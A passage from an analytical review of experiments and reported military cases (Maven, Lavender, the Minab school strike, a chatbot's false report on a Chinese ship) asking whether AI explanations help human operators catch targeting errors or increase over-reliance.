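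In Skraaning and Jamieson's work, which the review also includes, licensed nuclear plant operators responded faster when information about automatic equipment appeared beside the equipment on their displays. When an automated system ran the whole plant and separate screens showed its activities, the operators detected fewer deviations and verified less. But in 12 of the 17 experiments, the participants were not experts in the work they were simulating, and the vehicle and convoy experiments also relied almost entirely on students. Trained analysts might use the reasons better, or they might come to over-rely on the aid, as the radiologists did.

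One part of targeting, Maven's ranking of aircraft, closely resembles the vehicle task because an operator could check the ranking against a map and a fuel table. An operator could also check parts of an estimate of civilian harm. If the aid lists the buildings that a bomb would damage but leaves out a school that is on the map, the operator could see the omission in a display of the aid's reasoning, just as the graph shows that a storm is missing.

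Deciding whether the truck is a launcher is different, because the map has no figure to check "shape 50%" against and no calculation gives the right answer. The Recommender's graphs show the calculation that produced its advice, so its errors are visible in them, whereas a heat map or a written reason may not show an aid's errors. The students also learned after every mission whether they had been right, which operators in a war seldom do.

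Errors also have different consequences in targeting. In the vehicle task, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice both meant sending the wrong vehicle. The most common benefit in these experiments was that participants accepted more of the right recommendations, which in targeting would mean more strikes on valid targets and about as many on wrong ones as before. The evidence that reasons can reduce wrong approvals comes mainly from the first convoy experiment, in which students could check a reason of a few words against separate messages from command.

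## Highlighted image regions in visual search and detection

The most readily available explanation for a neural network's label of an object in an image is a saliency map, or heat map. The operator is supposed to compare its bright regions with the object. If every tank in the training images stood at the edge of a forest, the network may have learned to recognize the forest edge and may label a tractor parked there as a tank. If the heat map is brightest over the trees, the operator can see that the label is based on the background and reject it. Developers of recognition software for radar images worry about the same fault. *LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* proposes a measure to accompany the network's usual score and uses it to examine how much the network depends on the target and how much on irrelevant background.

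### One map for a launcher and a load of pipes

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) describes three common ways to make these maps. The easiest to follow, called LIME, alters parts of the image and records how the network's output changes. The table illustrates this with invented scores for two trucks that a network labeled as rocket launchers, one of them wrongly.

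| Part of the image hidden | "Launcher" score, real launcher | "Launcher" score, truck carrying pipes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Long shape on the truck bed | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Cab | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trees behind the truck | 0.89 | 0.87 |

For both trucks, the score falls sharply only when the software hides the long shape, so both heat maps are brightest there. The software computes the map from the image and the network alone, so if the network mistakes a bundle of pipes for a launch rail, the map will look just as it does for a correct detection.

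A heat map can expose an error if the network relied on the wrong part of the image, but not if it relied on the right part and misclassified it. It can also make an operator doubt a correct label. For example, fresh wheel tracks may be a good clue to a launcher under a net, but an operator who sees bare ground highlighted could easily think the network made a mistake.

### Sixty-eight studies of saliency maps

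Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's behaviour rather than their preferences. Of the 47 studies that compared maps with no explanation, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found a cost and 70 per cent found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can report more than one of these results for different conditions or measures. The findings are mixed, and these percentages don't measure the size of the effects.

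Müller divides the tasks into two groups. In tasks about the image, people decide what it shows, such as whether a scan contains a tumour. In tasks about the AI, they might, for instance, predict the network's answer or work out whether it relies on something it shouldn't. Müller concludes in the final version of the review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (*International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*, 2025), that benefits were less common in tasks about the image and that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results.

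Going by the list of studies in the 2024 version, about two thirds of those purely about the AI found some benefit, compared with 5 of the 15 purely about the image. Those five offer little to someone checking targets. Two used the maps as feedback to teach people fine distinctions, such as between similar birds, and tested them afterwards. Another showed only that people recognize objects better from the regions a map picks out than from random patches. In the fourth, one type of map helped chess players choose moves, but two other types made them play worse.

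The fifth study, by Sayres and colleagues, comes closest to targeting. Doctors examined photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Heat maps made them more accurate when the disease was present and less accurate when it was absent, apparently because they became more willing to report disease in either case. An analyst who responded to heat maps in the same way would find more launchers but also mistake more trucks carrying pipes for launchers.

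In tasks about the AI, maps mostly helped people when the AI was wrong, but in tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right. Müller attributes this to the different uses people have for the maps. Someone inspecting a network needs to notice when it has done something odd, and a bright patch in the wrong place is a sign of that. Someone classifying an image needs to know which features to look at, and a map from a network that has made a mistake will highlight the wrong features or misrepresent the right ones.

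An operator who accepts or rejects a "launcher" label is judging both the image and the AI. Müller counts accepting or rejecting an AI's answer as a task about the AI, which would put targeting in the more promising group, but admits that the boundary is blurred. The more specific results are less promising. Several studies found that maps highlighting image regions made people agree with the AI more without making them more accurate, and in some of these studies people accepted wrong answers. The strongest evidence of benefit is for checking a network for systematic bias, which is normally a job for developers and testers. This fits Wood's view that explanations are mostly of value to engineers.

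The quality of a map also seems to matter surprisingly little. People who estimated the ages of faces did equally well with normal and distorted maps. In another experiment, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. If a map's content makes no difference to people's accuracy, they are probably not using it to check anything.

The review is a limited guide to targeting. Only 6 of the 68 studies used experts in the field the images came from, and almost half reported no statistical analysis of people's performance. Müller also excluded several studies of target detection because they compared AI plus a map with no AI at all, so the map's effect could not be separated from the AI's.

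### Three wrong results in a row

Airport baggage screening is a closer match, because a person searches a cluttered image for weapons, helped by software that marks what it finds. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 280 members of the US public screened 39 X-ray images of bags with an AI. The AI was right about the first 12 bags, wrong about the next three and right about the last 24. Some people saw three false alarms, in which the AI reported a forbidden object that wasn't there, and the others saw three misses, in which it failed to report a real one.

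Along with the AI's answer, some participants saw a saliency map, others saw the two most similar objects of the same kind from the AI's training images, and a control group saw no explanation. Everyone said whether they agreed with the AI, and could then open the bag, which took 10 seconds but revealed the correct answer.

When the AI made its three errors, people in the saliency-map groups agreed with it less than people in the similar-case groups did, and their final decisions were more accurate. Wang and colleagues report the difference in agreement as an odds ratio of 0.30. For example, if people in the map groups had agreed with 10 per cent of the wrong results, people in the similar-case groups would have agreed with about 27 per cent.

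The similar cases probably had a bad effect partly because the software took them only from the category that the AI had chosen. If the AI mistook an umbrella handle for a gun, the operator would see two pictures of guns that supported the mistake. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies with better results included examples from several categories. A targeting aid could likewise show the launchers most similar to the truck next to the most similar trucks that turned out to be harmless. The baggage result is not a reason to abandon examples, since they usually worked better than saliency maps in Müller's review.

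Wang and colleagues suggest that the map helped by showing people where the AI's attention was misplaced. But few participants could have seen a map or a similar case when the AI made an error. When the AI missed an object, the explanation was only a sentence saying that it had found nothing. A third of the explanation groups received explanations only for difficult bags, and all three errors were in easy ones. People could therefore see a picture with a wrong result in only 4 of the 12 explanation groups, and in two of those they had to ask for it. Unless the effect in these four groups was very large, the difference must partly reflect habits people formed on earlier bags, such as a tendency to agree with the AI after seeing a dozen convincing pairs of examples.

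The experiment shows that saliency maps did better than one-sided examples, but it offers only weak evidence that they are better than no explanation, which is the more important comparison for deciding whether to add maps at all. People who received a map with every bag did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy from people who received no explanation. Receiving similar cases with every bag raised agreement over the whole session without improving accuracy. This comparison had about 40 people per display, and each person saw three wrong results, so it could have missed a moderate effect on how people responded to them.

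The errors were also unusually easy to catch. Wang and colleagues chose bags that a beginner could judge by looking, because they were studying how trust changes after people notice a mistake. Only one of the original 281 participants agreed with all three wrong results, and the researchers excluded that person for apparent inattention. The exclusion hardly changes the averages, but agreeing with every wrong result could also be a sign of over-reliance, which the study was meant to examine. A map might help more, or mislead more, when the operator can't easily see whether the aid is right.

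False alarms are more relevant to targeting than misses, because a target that the aid misses never appears as a recommendation. People opened bags more often during false alarms than during misses (odds ratio 3.4). Wang and colleagues partly credit the visual explanations for this, but an alarm gives people a reason to check with or without a picture, and people opened bags about equally often whether they saw maps, similar cases or no explanation. A targeting operator who doubts a recommendation can rarely resolve that doubt in 10 seconds, as these participants could.

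### Mine hunters and camouflaged objects

The baggage screeners were members of the public, but a French-led study, Richard, Habonneau and colleagues' *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), tested heat maps on operators who look for sea mines in sonar images. The operators classified objects on the seabed with several levels of help, ranging from none to a neural network's answer with a heat map.

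According to the related conference paper, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, the researchers recorded how often operators classified objects correctly, how often they raised false alarms and how long they took. The heat maps did not improve the classifications and made operators slower, but half of the operators still saw some use in them.

The published summaries give no figures for these effects and do not report accuracy separately for cases in which the network was wrong. The false-alarm rate can't replace that measure because it counts every harmless object that an operator called a mine, including those the network had classified correctly. The maps may have helped operators catch some of the network's errors but also led them to reject some of its correct answers, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. Even then, the maps would have offered little benefit for the extra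 time they took. A mine hunter who sees a bright patch over a rounded object and its shadow knows which object the network meant, but still has to decide whether it is a mine or a rock.

An explanation can also hold people's attention without giving them more information. Hogue's 2026 University of Oklahoma dissertation, *From Transparency to Agency*, compared two systems for finding camouflaged objects in images. MURDOC had interactive explanations, and FACE was the baseline. Each of the 150 participants used one system for a series of detection tasks and then answered questionnaires.

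Participants who had used MURDOC rated it as more interactive and were more engaged. They did not understand it significantly better, and trusted it only modestly more. Hogue calls the combination of good understanding and moderate willingness to rely on the output an "understanding–trust gap". The gap may be appropriate, since someone who understands a moderately good detector ought to rely on it only moderately. These results measure participants' views of the systems, not whether they found more hidden objects or rejected more wrong detections. Because the study compared two systems, features other than the explanations could also have affected the ratings.

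Hogue proposes giving users more control, and has built a prototype in which they can select a region of the image and adjust the detector's sensitivity. Adjusting the sensitivity would let an operator trade missed objects for false alarms, much as moving their own cut-off does, but it can't make the detector better at telling a soldier from a bush. Selecting a region seems more promising because the operator can contribute knowledge the detector lacks, such as where a patrol was last seen.

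Users' opinions also did not show which display was best in an experiment by Kares and colleagues. The 166 participants, who had degrees in computing or communications technology, used one of three kinds of saliency map to judge how accurate an image classifier was. Trust and satisfaction did not differ among the three groups, but participants who used Grad-CAM made the best judgments of the classifier. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures that engineers use to rate maps without testing people, so a buyer relying on either those measures or user ratings would have had no reason to choose Grad-CAM.

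The baggage study has similar mismatches. People rated the AI more favourably after the session than before, despite the three errors. Those who received explanations on request reported more trust in the AI than those who always received them, but the two groups agreed with it about equally often.

### Highlights that help people search

Highlighting does have one well-supported use, helping people find things. *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting* (2016) reports an experiment in which people looked for a target in satellite images, each 1,000 pixels square. A classifier highlighted the target's likely locations. Average search time fell from 9.7 seconds without highlights to 5.4 with them.

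Every image contained exactly one target, and people kept clicking until they found it. They never had to decide whether a highlighted object was a target at all, so the result concerns search speed, not how well people distinguish targets from other objects. The highlight directed their eyes to a place, and they then recognized the object without further help. If the highlight was in the wrong place, they could look elsewhere.

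Looking outside the highlighted area takes time, though, and people don't always do it. Müller cites earlier research on visual inspection in which correct highlights consistently improved performance, while wrong ones made people miss real targets and report ones that weren't there. In a study of quality control by Müller and others, people did worse with misplaced highlights than with none, and misplaced highlights did more harm than any other kind of software error. An analyst whose display highlights an empty barn may be slower to notice the launcher behind it, or may miss it entirely.

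The yellow box that Maven draws around a truck is already a pointer of this kind, as were the labels that the Australian cadets ignored. A heat map that highlights the truck adds little, because the analyst is already looking there. The map is informative mainly when it highlights something outside the box, such as the trees or the road. Testers could look for such cases before the aid is fielded, so that an armed force doesn't have to wait for an operator to notice them during a mission. They could run the aid on thousands of images with known answers, pick out the detections that depend on the background, and either correct the network or tell operators where it is unreliable.

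## Written reasons and displays of agreement between sources

A written reason states the case for a recommendation in words, whereas an operator has to interpret the bright patches on a heat map. Language models, which Maven seems to use already, can write one for any recommendation in seconds. Researchers have tested written reasons mostly in civilian tasks, such as judging reviews or the prices of used cars. These experiments are the best evidence that explanations can lead people to accept more wrong advice, although the increase is small or uncertain in several of them.

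### Beer, books and logic questions

The concern goes back to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Earlier experiments had often found that people did better with explained advice, but the AI in those experiments was usually much more accurate than the people. In one test on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, the AI 87 per cent, and people with the AI's explained advice 75 per cent. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often would raise their accuracy, though using the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

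Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to decide whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Some people saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a sentence or two of argument for the logic questions.

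Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence alone. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But for the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had found those reviews easy, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI make obvious mistakes and relied on it less, much as the Australian cadets did with their labels.

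### Narratives of three strengths

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested longer texts written by a language model. Marusich, of the US Army Research Laboratory, had earlier contributed to *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), which found that AI predictions tended to help people but that explaining the predictions gave no further benefit.

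In the new experiment, 320 people read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. The model GPT-4o also made a prediction, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. A quarter of the participants saw only this prediction. The rest also saw an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The model had to predict first and then argue for its prediction, so wrong predictions also came with supporting arguments.

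Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays (p = 0.44), but the share of predictions that people followed did (p = 0.03), most clearly between the neutral explanation and no explanation. Marusich and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more as the text became more persuasive, but the extremely persuasive version had less effect than the neutral one, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Writing an aid's explanations in a sober style therefore does not protect against over-reliance.

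The extra reliance seems to have come largely from people accepting wrong predictions. This finding is from an exploratory analysis, and the unchanged accuracy supports it less than it might seem to. Suppose explanations led people to follow 5 more of every 100 predictions, right or wrong. With an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, accuracy would rise by only 2 points. The experiment could easily have missed such a gain, because each display had 80 users who made 20 decisions each, which gives the difference in accuracy between two displays a margin of error of roughly 3 points. For accuracy to stay exactly the same, the acceptance rate for wrong predictions would have to rise more than twice as much as the rate for right ones.

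Only 49 of the 160 people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI predictions they received, compared with 37 of the 160 who saw a persuasive one. That difference could also be due to chance. The explanations came from a model that is now old, but Marusich and colleagues generated similar ones with newer models and don't expect the newer ones to change the results much.

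### Slower answers and more errors

People took much longer to respond after the extremely persuasive text than with the other displays. The words appeared one at a time (about 6 seconds per 100 words on average), and timing began only when the text was complete, so the measured times leave out much of the reading. The longer responses are evidence against the idea that written reasons always speed up approval. But people may not have used the extra time to check the prediction, and they were no more accurate.

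In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that people decided more slowly and over-relied on the AI more when they saw written reasons. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's advice was right 80 per cent of the time. People spent 6 to 7 seconds on each item when they saw only the AI's answer and 10 to 12 seconds when they also saw written reasons. When the AI was wrong, people gave its answer about 78 per cent of the time with written reasons and 72 per cent without them, averaged over the displays.

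The advice did not cause some of those errors, because people got 53 per cent of similar items wrong without any AI. The increase from 72 to 78 per cent was statistically significant, but each person saw only four wrong answers per display. Highlighting phrases in the tutor's reply slowed people as much as written reasons did, but did not significantly increase over-reliance. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy.

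A long approval time is weak evidence that an operator scrutinized the target, since they may have spent the extra seconds reading the targeting aid's argument instead.

### When two sources agree

An aid that combines a camera, a radar and intercepted signals can show what each source indicates as well as the combined answer. The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues is the closest test of such a display. A language model assessed each car's price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group also saw written reasons for the assessments they were shown.

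With both additions, people became more accurate overall despite overriding less of the wrong advice. The following sums give the share of correct decisions, weighting right advice followed and wrong advice overridden by how common each kind of advice was:

Combined advice only: 0.75 × 67.8 + 0.25 × 43.8 = 61.8 per cent

Separate assessments and reasons added: 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4 = 66.9 per cent

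Mishra and colleagues call this share "appropriate reliance", but it is accuracy. At the same acceptance rates, the fuller display would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47 per cent of the time.

By the same figures, people with the fuller display accepted about 7 more right recommendations and 2 more wrong ones for every 100 they were shown. If operators responded to a targeting aid the same way, the fuller display would do more harm than good in the view of anyone who considers a wrong strike more than about three and a half times as bad as a missed launcher.

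The separate assessments seem to have done more harm than the written reasons. Each addition raised the share of correct advice that people followed by about 5 percentage points. But the separate assessments lowered the share of incorrect advice that people overrode from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent (p = 0.04), while the reasons lowered it only from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. The result for the separate assessments is firmer than the comparison between the two extreme groups because it uses all 240 people.

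Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right. The table shows how people responded, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Assessments of photographs and specifications | Separate assessments shown? | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
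|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | No | 71% | 63% | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Agree | Yes | 80% | 75% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Disagree | No | 69% | 54% | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Disagree | Yes | 69% | 53% | 0.4 | −0.3 |

When people could see that the assessments agreed, they were more willing to accept the advice but did not judge it any better. Seeing disagreement had no effect. The percentages for wrong advice are rough because each person saw only two wrong recommendations with agreement and two with disagreement, but the upper and lower halves of the table differ greatly.

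People were right to ignore the disagreement here, because it did not make an error more likely. They could not have known that, since they received no feedback. The display also didn't show what a disagreement meant, and each written reason covered only its own source, so nobody saw an explanation of why the photographs and the specifications disagreed. Operators might respond better to disagreement between sensors if they had learned that it often precedes a mistake.

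Agreement between real sensors can be good evidence, but only if they do not share their errors. A second sensor adds nothing if it is always wrong when the first is, just as an intercepted call adds nothing if the aid has already used it. A bundle of metal pipes shaped like a launch rail might well mislead both a camera model and a radar model.

In the car experiment, the same language model made both assessments and could have applied the same mistaken assumptions to the photographs and the specifications. An operator who sees "Image model: launcher. Radar model: launcher" can't tell from the screen whether the models' errors are independent or shared. Testers could find out how reliable such agreement is by checking how often it is wrong on targets with known answers.

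### A chat assistant for drone alerts

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, compared two ways of presenting the same reasons. Their 57 participants, all with some AI experience, checked 20 alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drone networks. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about 6. One group saw only its verdicts. Another had a dashboard that showed which measurements had influenced each verdict and what would have changed it. The third could question a language model, which answered in ordinary sentences based on the same analyses. Participants answered once before using their display and again afterwards.

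*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) defines relative self-reliance, a measure that Nguyen and colleagues used. It is the share of cases in which a person keeps the right answer, out of all cases in which the person is right at first and the AI is wrong. The remainder is the share of correct answers lost, which was used earlier to compare the military experiments.

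| Result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Correct first answers lost to wrong verdicts | 43% | 71% | 89% |
| Final answers that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The 89 per cent loss with the chat assistant is larger than any in the military experiments, including the one with the robot. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made it easier for people to accept the software's verdicts without checking the evidence. But each group had only about 19 people, and many of them can have had no more than one or two correct first answers to lose, so the gap between the dashboard and the chat assistant could be due to chance.

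The other two rows are more favorable to the dashboard. If every final answer either accepted or rejected the software's verdict, we can calculate how many right and wrong verdicts people accepted. Without explanations, people agreed with 14.8 of the 20 verdicts on average and gave 12.4 correct answers, which means they accepted 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts and 4.2 of the 6 wrong ones. The same calculation shows that people accepted 13 right verdicts and 4.2 wrong ones with the dashboard, and 13 and 4.8 with the chat assistant.

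By this estimate, the dashboard helped people accept more right verdicts without accepting more wrong ones, as in most of the vehicle experiments. Because relative self-reliance counts only cases where people drop correct answers, the dashboard must have led some people to do so while helping others notice errors they had missed at first. The chat assistant had the same benefit but also led people to accept about 0.5 more wrong verdicts in every 20. Its users still rated its explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard's (4.10 against 3.90).

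In an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found no benefit from explanations that identified important features, showed similar examples or did both. Displays with examples were associated with more reliance on wrong advice, even though they appeared to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

### Averages over many experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between explained and unexplained AI advice, with 999 observations. Explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. If people's scores typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, the average improvement is less than one point.

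The average effect of explanations is near zero, but they may help considerably in one task and do considerable harm in another. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment could be between −0.59 and 0.74.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made the same comparison with three times as many articles and 7,706 participants. The average improvement was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. Excluding studies with a high risk of bias reduced it to 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The improvement did not differ significantly between explanations that gave factor weights, similar examples or changes that would have altered the answer.

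The meta-analyses by Schemmer and colleagues and by Haag both measure accuracy, which can rise even as people get worse at catching errors. This happened in the used-car experiment, where the fullest display improved accuracy by 0.42 standard deviations, far more than the average in either meta-analysis. Both also excluded experiments in which the same people tried several displays, including the 2024 vehicle experiment, which had one of the better results for explanations. The averages may therefore slightly understate the benefit of displays like those in the vehicle experiment.

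*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. Across 106 experiments, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. This loss occurred mainly where AI alone outperformed people alone. In a bird identification task, an AI that was 73 per cent accurate helped people improve from 81 to 90 per cent. In a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, an equally accurate AI helped people improve from 55 to 69 per cent, but they would have reached 73 per cent by accepting all its answers.

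Explanations made no significant difference to these results. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because experiments with explanations also differed from those without them in tasks, participants and software.

A newer analysis seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and included 420 papers. The overall pattern was the same, but explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues describe this comparison as exploratory and don't claim that the explanations caused the improvement. Even if they did, people could have improved just by following a good AI more often.

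In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person in the process can be worthwhile even when the AI alone is more accurate, if the person prevents rare errors with very serious consequences. A strike on a family's house is such an error. None of the four meta-analyses pooled the rates at which people accepted wrong advice, so an armed force can't tell from their averages whether explanations would prevent more of these strikes or fewer.

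## What is known about explanations and approval times in real operations

Public knowledge of targeting aids in war comes mostly from journalists with anonymous sources, along with a few official statements and leaks from investigations. None of these accounts gives the rates at which operators accept right and wrong recommendations. But some describe what people saw, how long they had and how an error was discovered, so we can at least ask whether a better explanation would have prevented the error.

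### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known approval time comes from the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which published interviews with six intelligence officers in April 2024. The officers described Lavender, software that lists people it rates as likely militants. One reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the person was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts the outlet's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system made errors as much as 10 per cent of the time.

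Checking a person's sex can catch only some of those errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 names are wrong, and two of the ten belong to women using a militant's old phone. An officer who does the check perfectly will reject the two women but approve the eight men, who make up 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations. Spending two minutes on each name instead of 20 seconds would help only if the officer used the time to find out something else, such as who has the phone now.

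In a statement to the *Guardian* that month, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists, called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts of the checking could be accurate, since the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules require.

Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reporting. In a footnote, they call it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, and attribute Lavender's use to the confidence levels that commanders were prepared to accept. They cite one newspaper article for this (Dwoskin, 2024). Both accounts could be true, since a commander can accept a low confidence level and officers can then approve each name in seconds. But if the commander's choice caused most of the errors, explanations on the officers'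 screens could have done little to prevent them. The commander would have set the cut-off before any officer saw a name, and an officer who doubted a name would have needed the authority to refuse someone the rules already counted as a target.

The 20-second figure concerns Lavender and may not apply to Gospel, which recommends buildings. It is also unclear what evidence officers saw beside each name Lavender listed. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) review reported cases from Project Maven and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. They warn that people without privileged access can hardly identify the precise role of such software in a particular use of force.

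### How long Maven's users have

The published figures on Maven are about speed and volume. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. Twenty people achieved results comparable to those of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it gained language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also warned that people's ability to cross-check is eroding.

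This capacity was used in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long each approval took, because many people can review targets at the same time and may have approved some of them long before the war. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had reviewed all 1,000 that day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. At 5,000 targets a day, they would have had less than three minutes. The number of people who reviewed targets in Iran isn't public, nor is how they divided their time.

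Claims about speed have the same gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a claim that AI tools cut processes from hours or days to seconds, while Kahn and colleagues say minutes. Neither figure shows which steps got shorter. If software cuts the search for a target from three hours to one minute and the check still takes ten minutes, the whole process is much faster and the check is as thorough as before.

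Public descriptions of Maven also give more detail about how users choose a weapon than about why they should believe a target is valid. For example, the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* summarizes a March talk in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, described how Maven identified the unit best placed to strike and proposed approach routes and munitions.

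Accounts of the language model's role differ. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cites sources familiar with the operations who describe Anthropic's model Claude as one of the tools that flagged potential targets for commanders. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The difference may be small in practice if a point of interest goes straight to someone who has to approve or refuse a strike on it.

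### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The details here come from Schuler (2026), *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and rest on four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into a standard-format report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to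 board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

The commanders who received the chatbot's report were in much the same position as an operator with a written reason on the screen, although the chatbot was not strictly a targeting aid because it didn't present a target to accept or reject. The software had reached a conclusion and then written it up, like the model in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues that had to make its prediction before giving an argument for it. The standard format would have made a true finding and a false one look equally official. If the report mentioned both public and classified sources, readers may also have assumed that the sources independently agreed, although one chatbot had interpreted both.

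It isn't publicly known whether the report cited particular documents or disclosed the use of AI, whether the analyst checked the chatbot's answer, or what made officials look again. Keating calls the episode a textbook case of automation bias, but that description fits the analyst better than the officials who stopped the operation. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Keating interviewed, points out that bad officers also failed to pass on their uncertainty before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

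The intelligence behind the report revealed the error, and a link to the relevant passage of the manifest might have revealed it before any aircraft took off. That is a reason to show source data instead of a polished summary, but it is a single case, and we know about it because someone caught the mistake.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths. The school had once been inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, described by Air Force Times, a wall was built between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016. The American targeting database still listed the site as part of a naval base. Just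 Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry traced the strike to this outdated record, which came from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Several pieces of evidence could have exposed the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, describes an analyst's 2019 note about changes at the site. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports CNN's finding that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence. The table shows where each was.

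| Evidence | Where it was | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's note of 2019 | A tool with no link to the targeting database | It never reached the database |
| Alerts that records were out of date | The target-development platform | Senior commanders bypassed them |
| Images of the new wall and a separate entrance | Satellite archives | Reviewers seem not to have compared old and new images |
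| The school's website and social media | The public internet | Analysts missed the school or failed to add it to the database |

The alerts amounted to reliability information, and they were correct. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports from anonymous sources that senior commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that a target could be added to the strike list only with a senior officer's approval. So people with the authority to refuse went ahead despite having a reason to doubt the intelligence.

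The reporting does not give the share of targets that carried an alert. If most did, commanders could not have used the alert to tell which site held a school. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 targets had one and each took an analyst an hour to recheck, twenty analysts working 12 hours a day would have needed two and a half days. A commander who would not wait that long could still have set aside the sites closest to houses and schools, but only with up-to-date information about what was near them.

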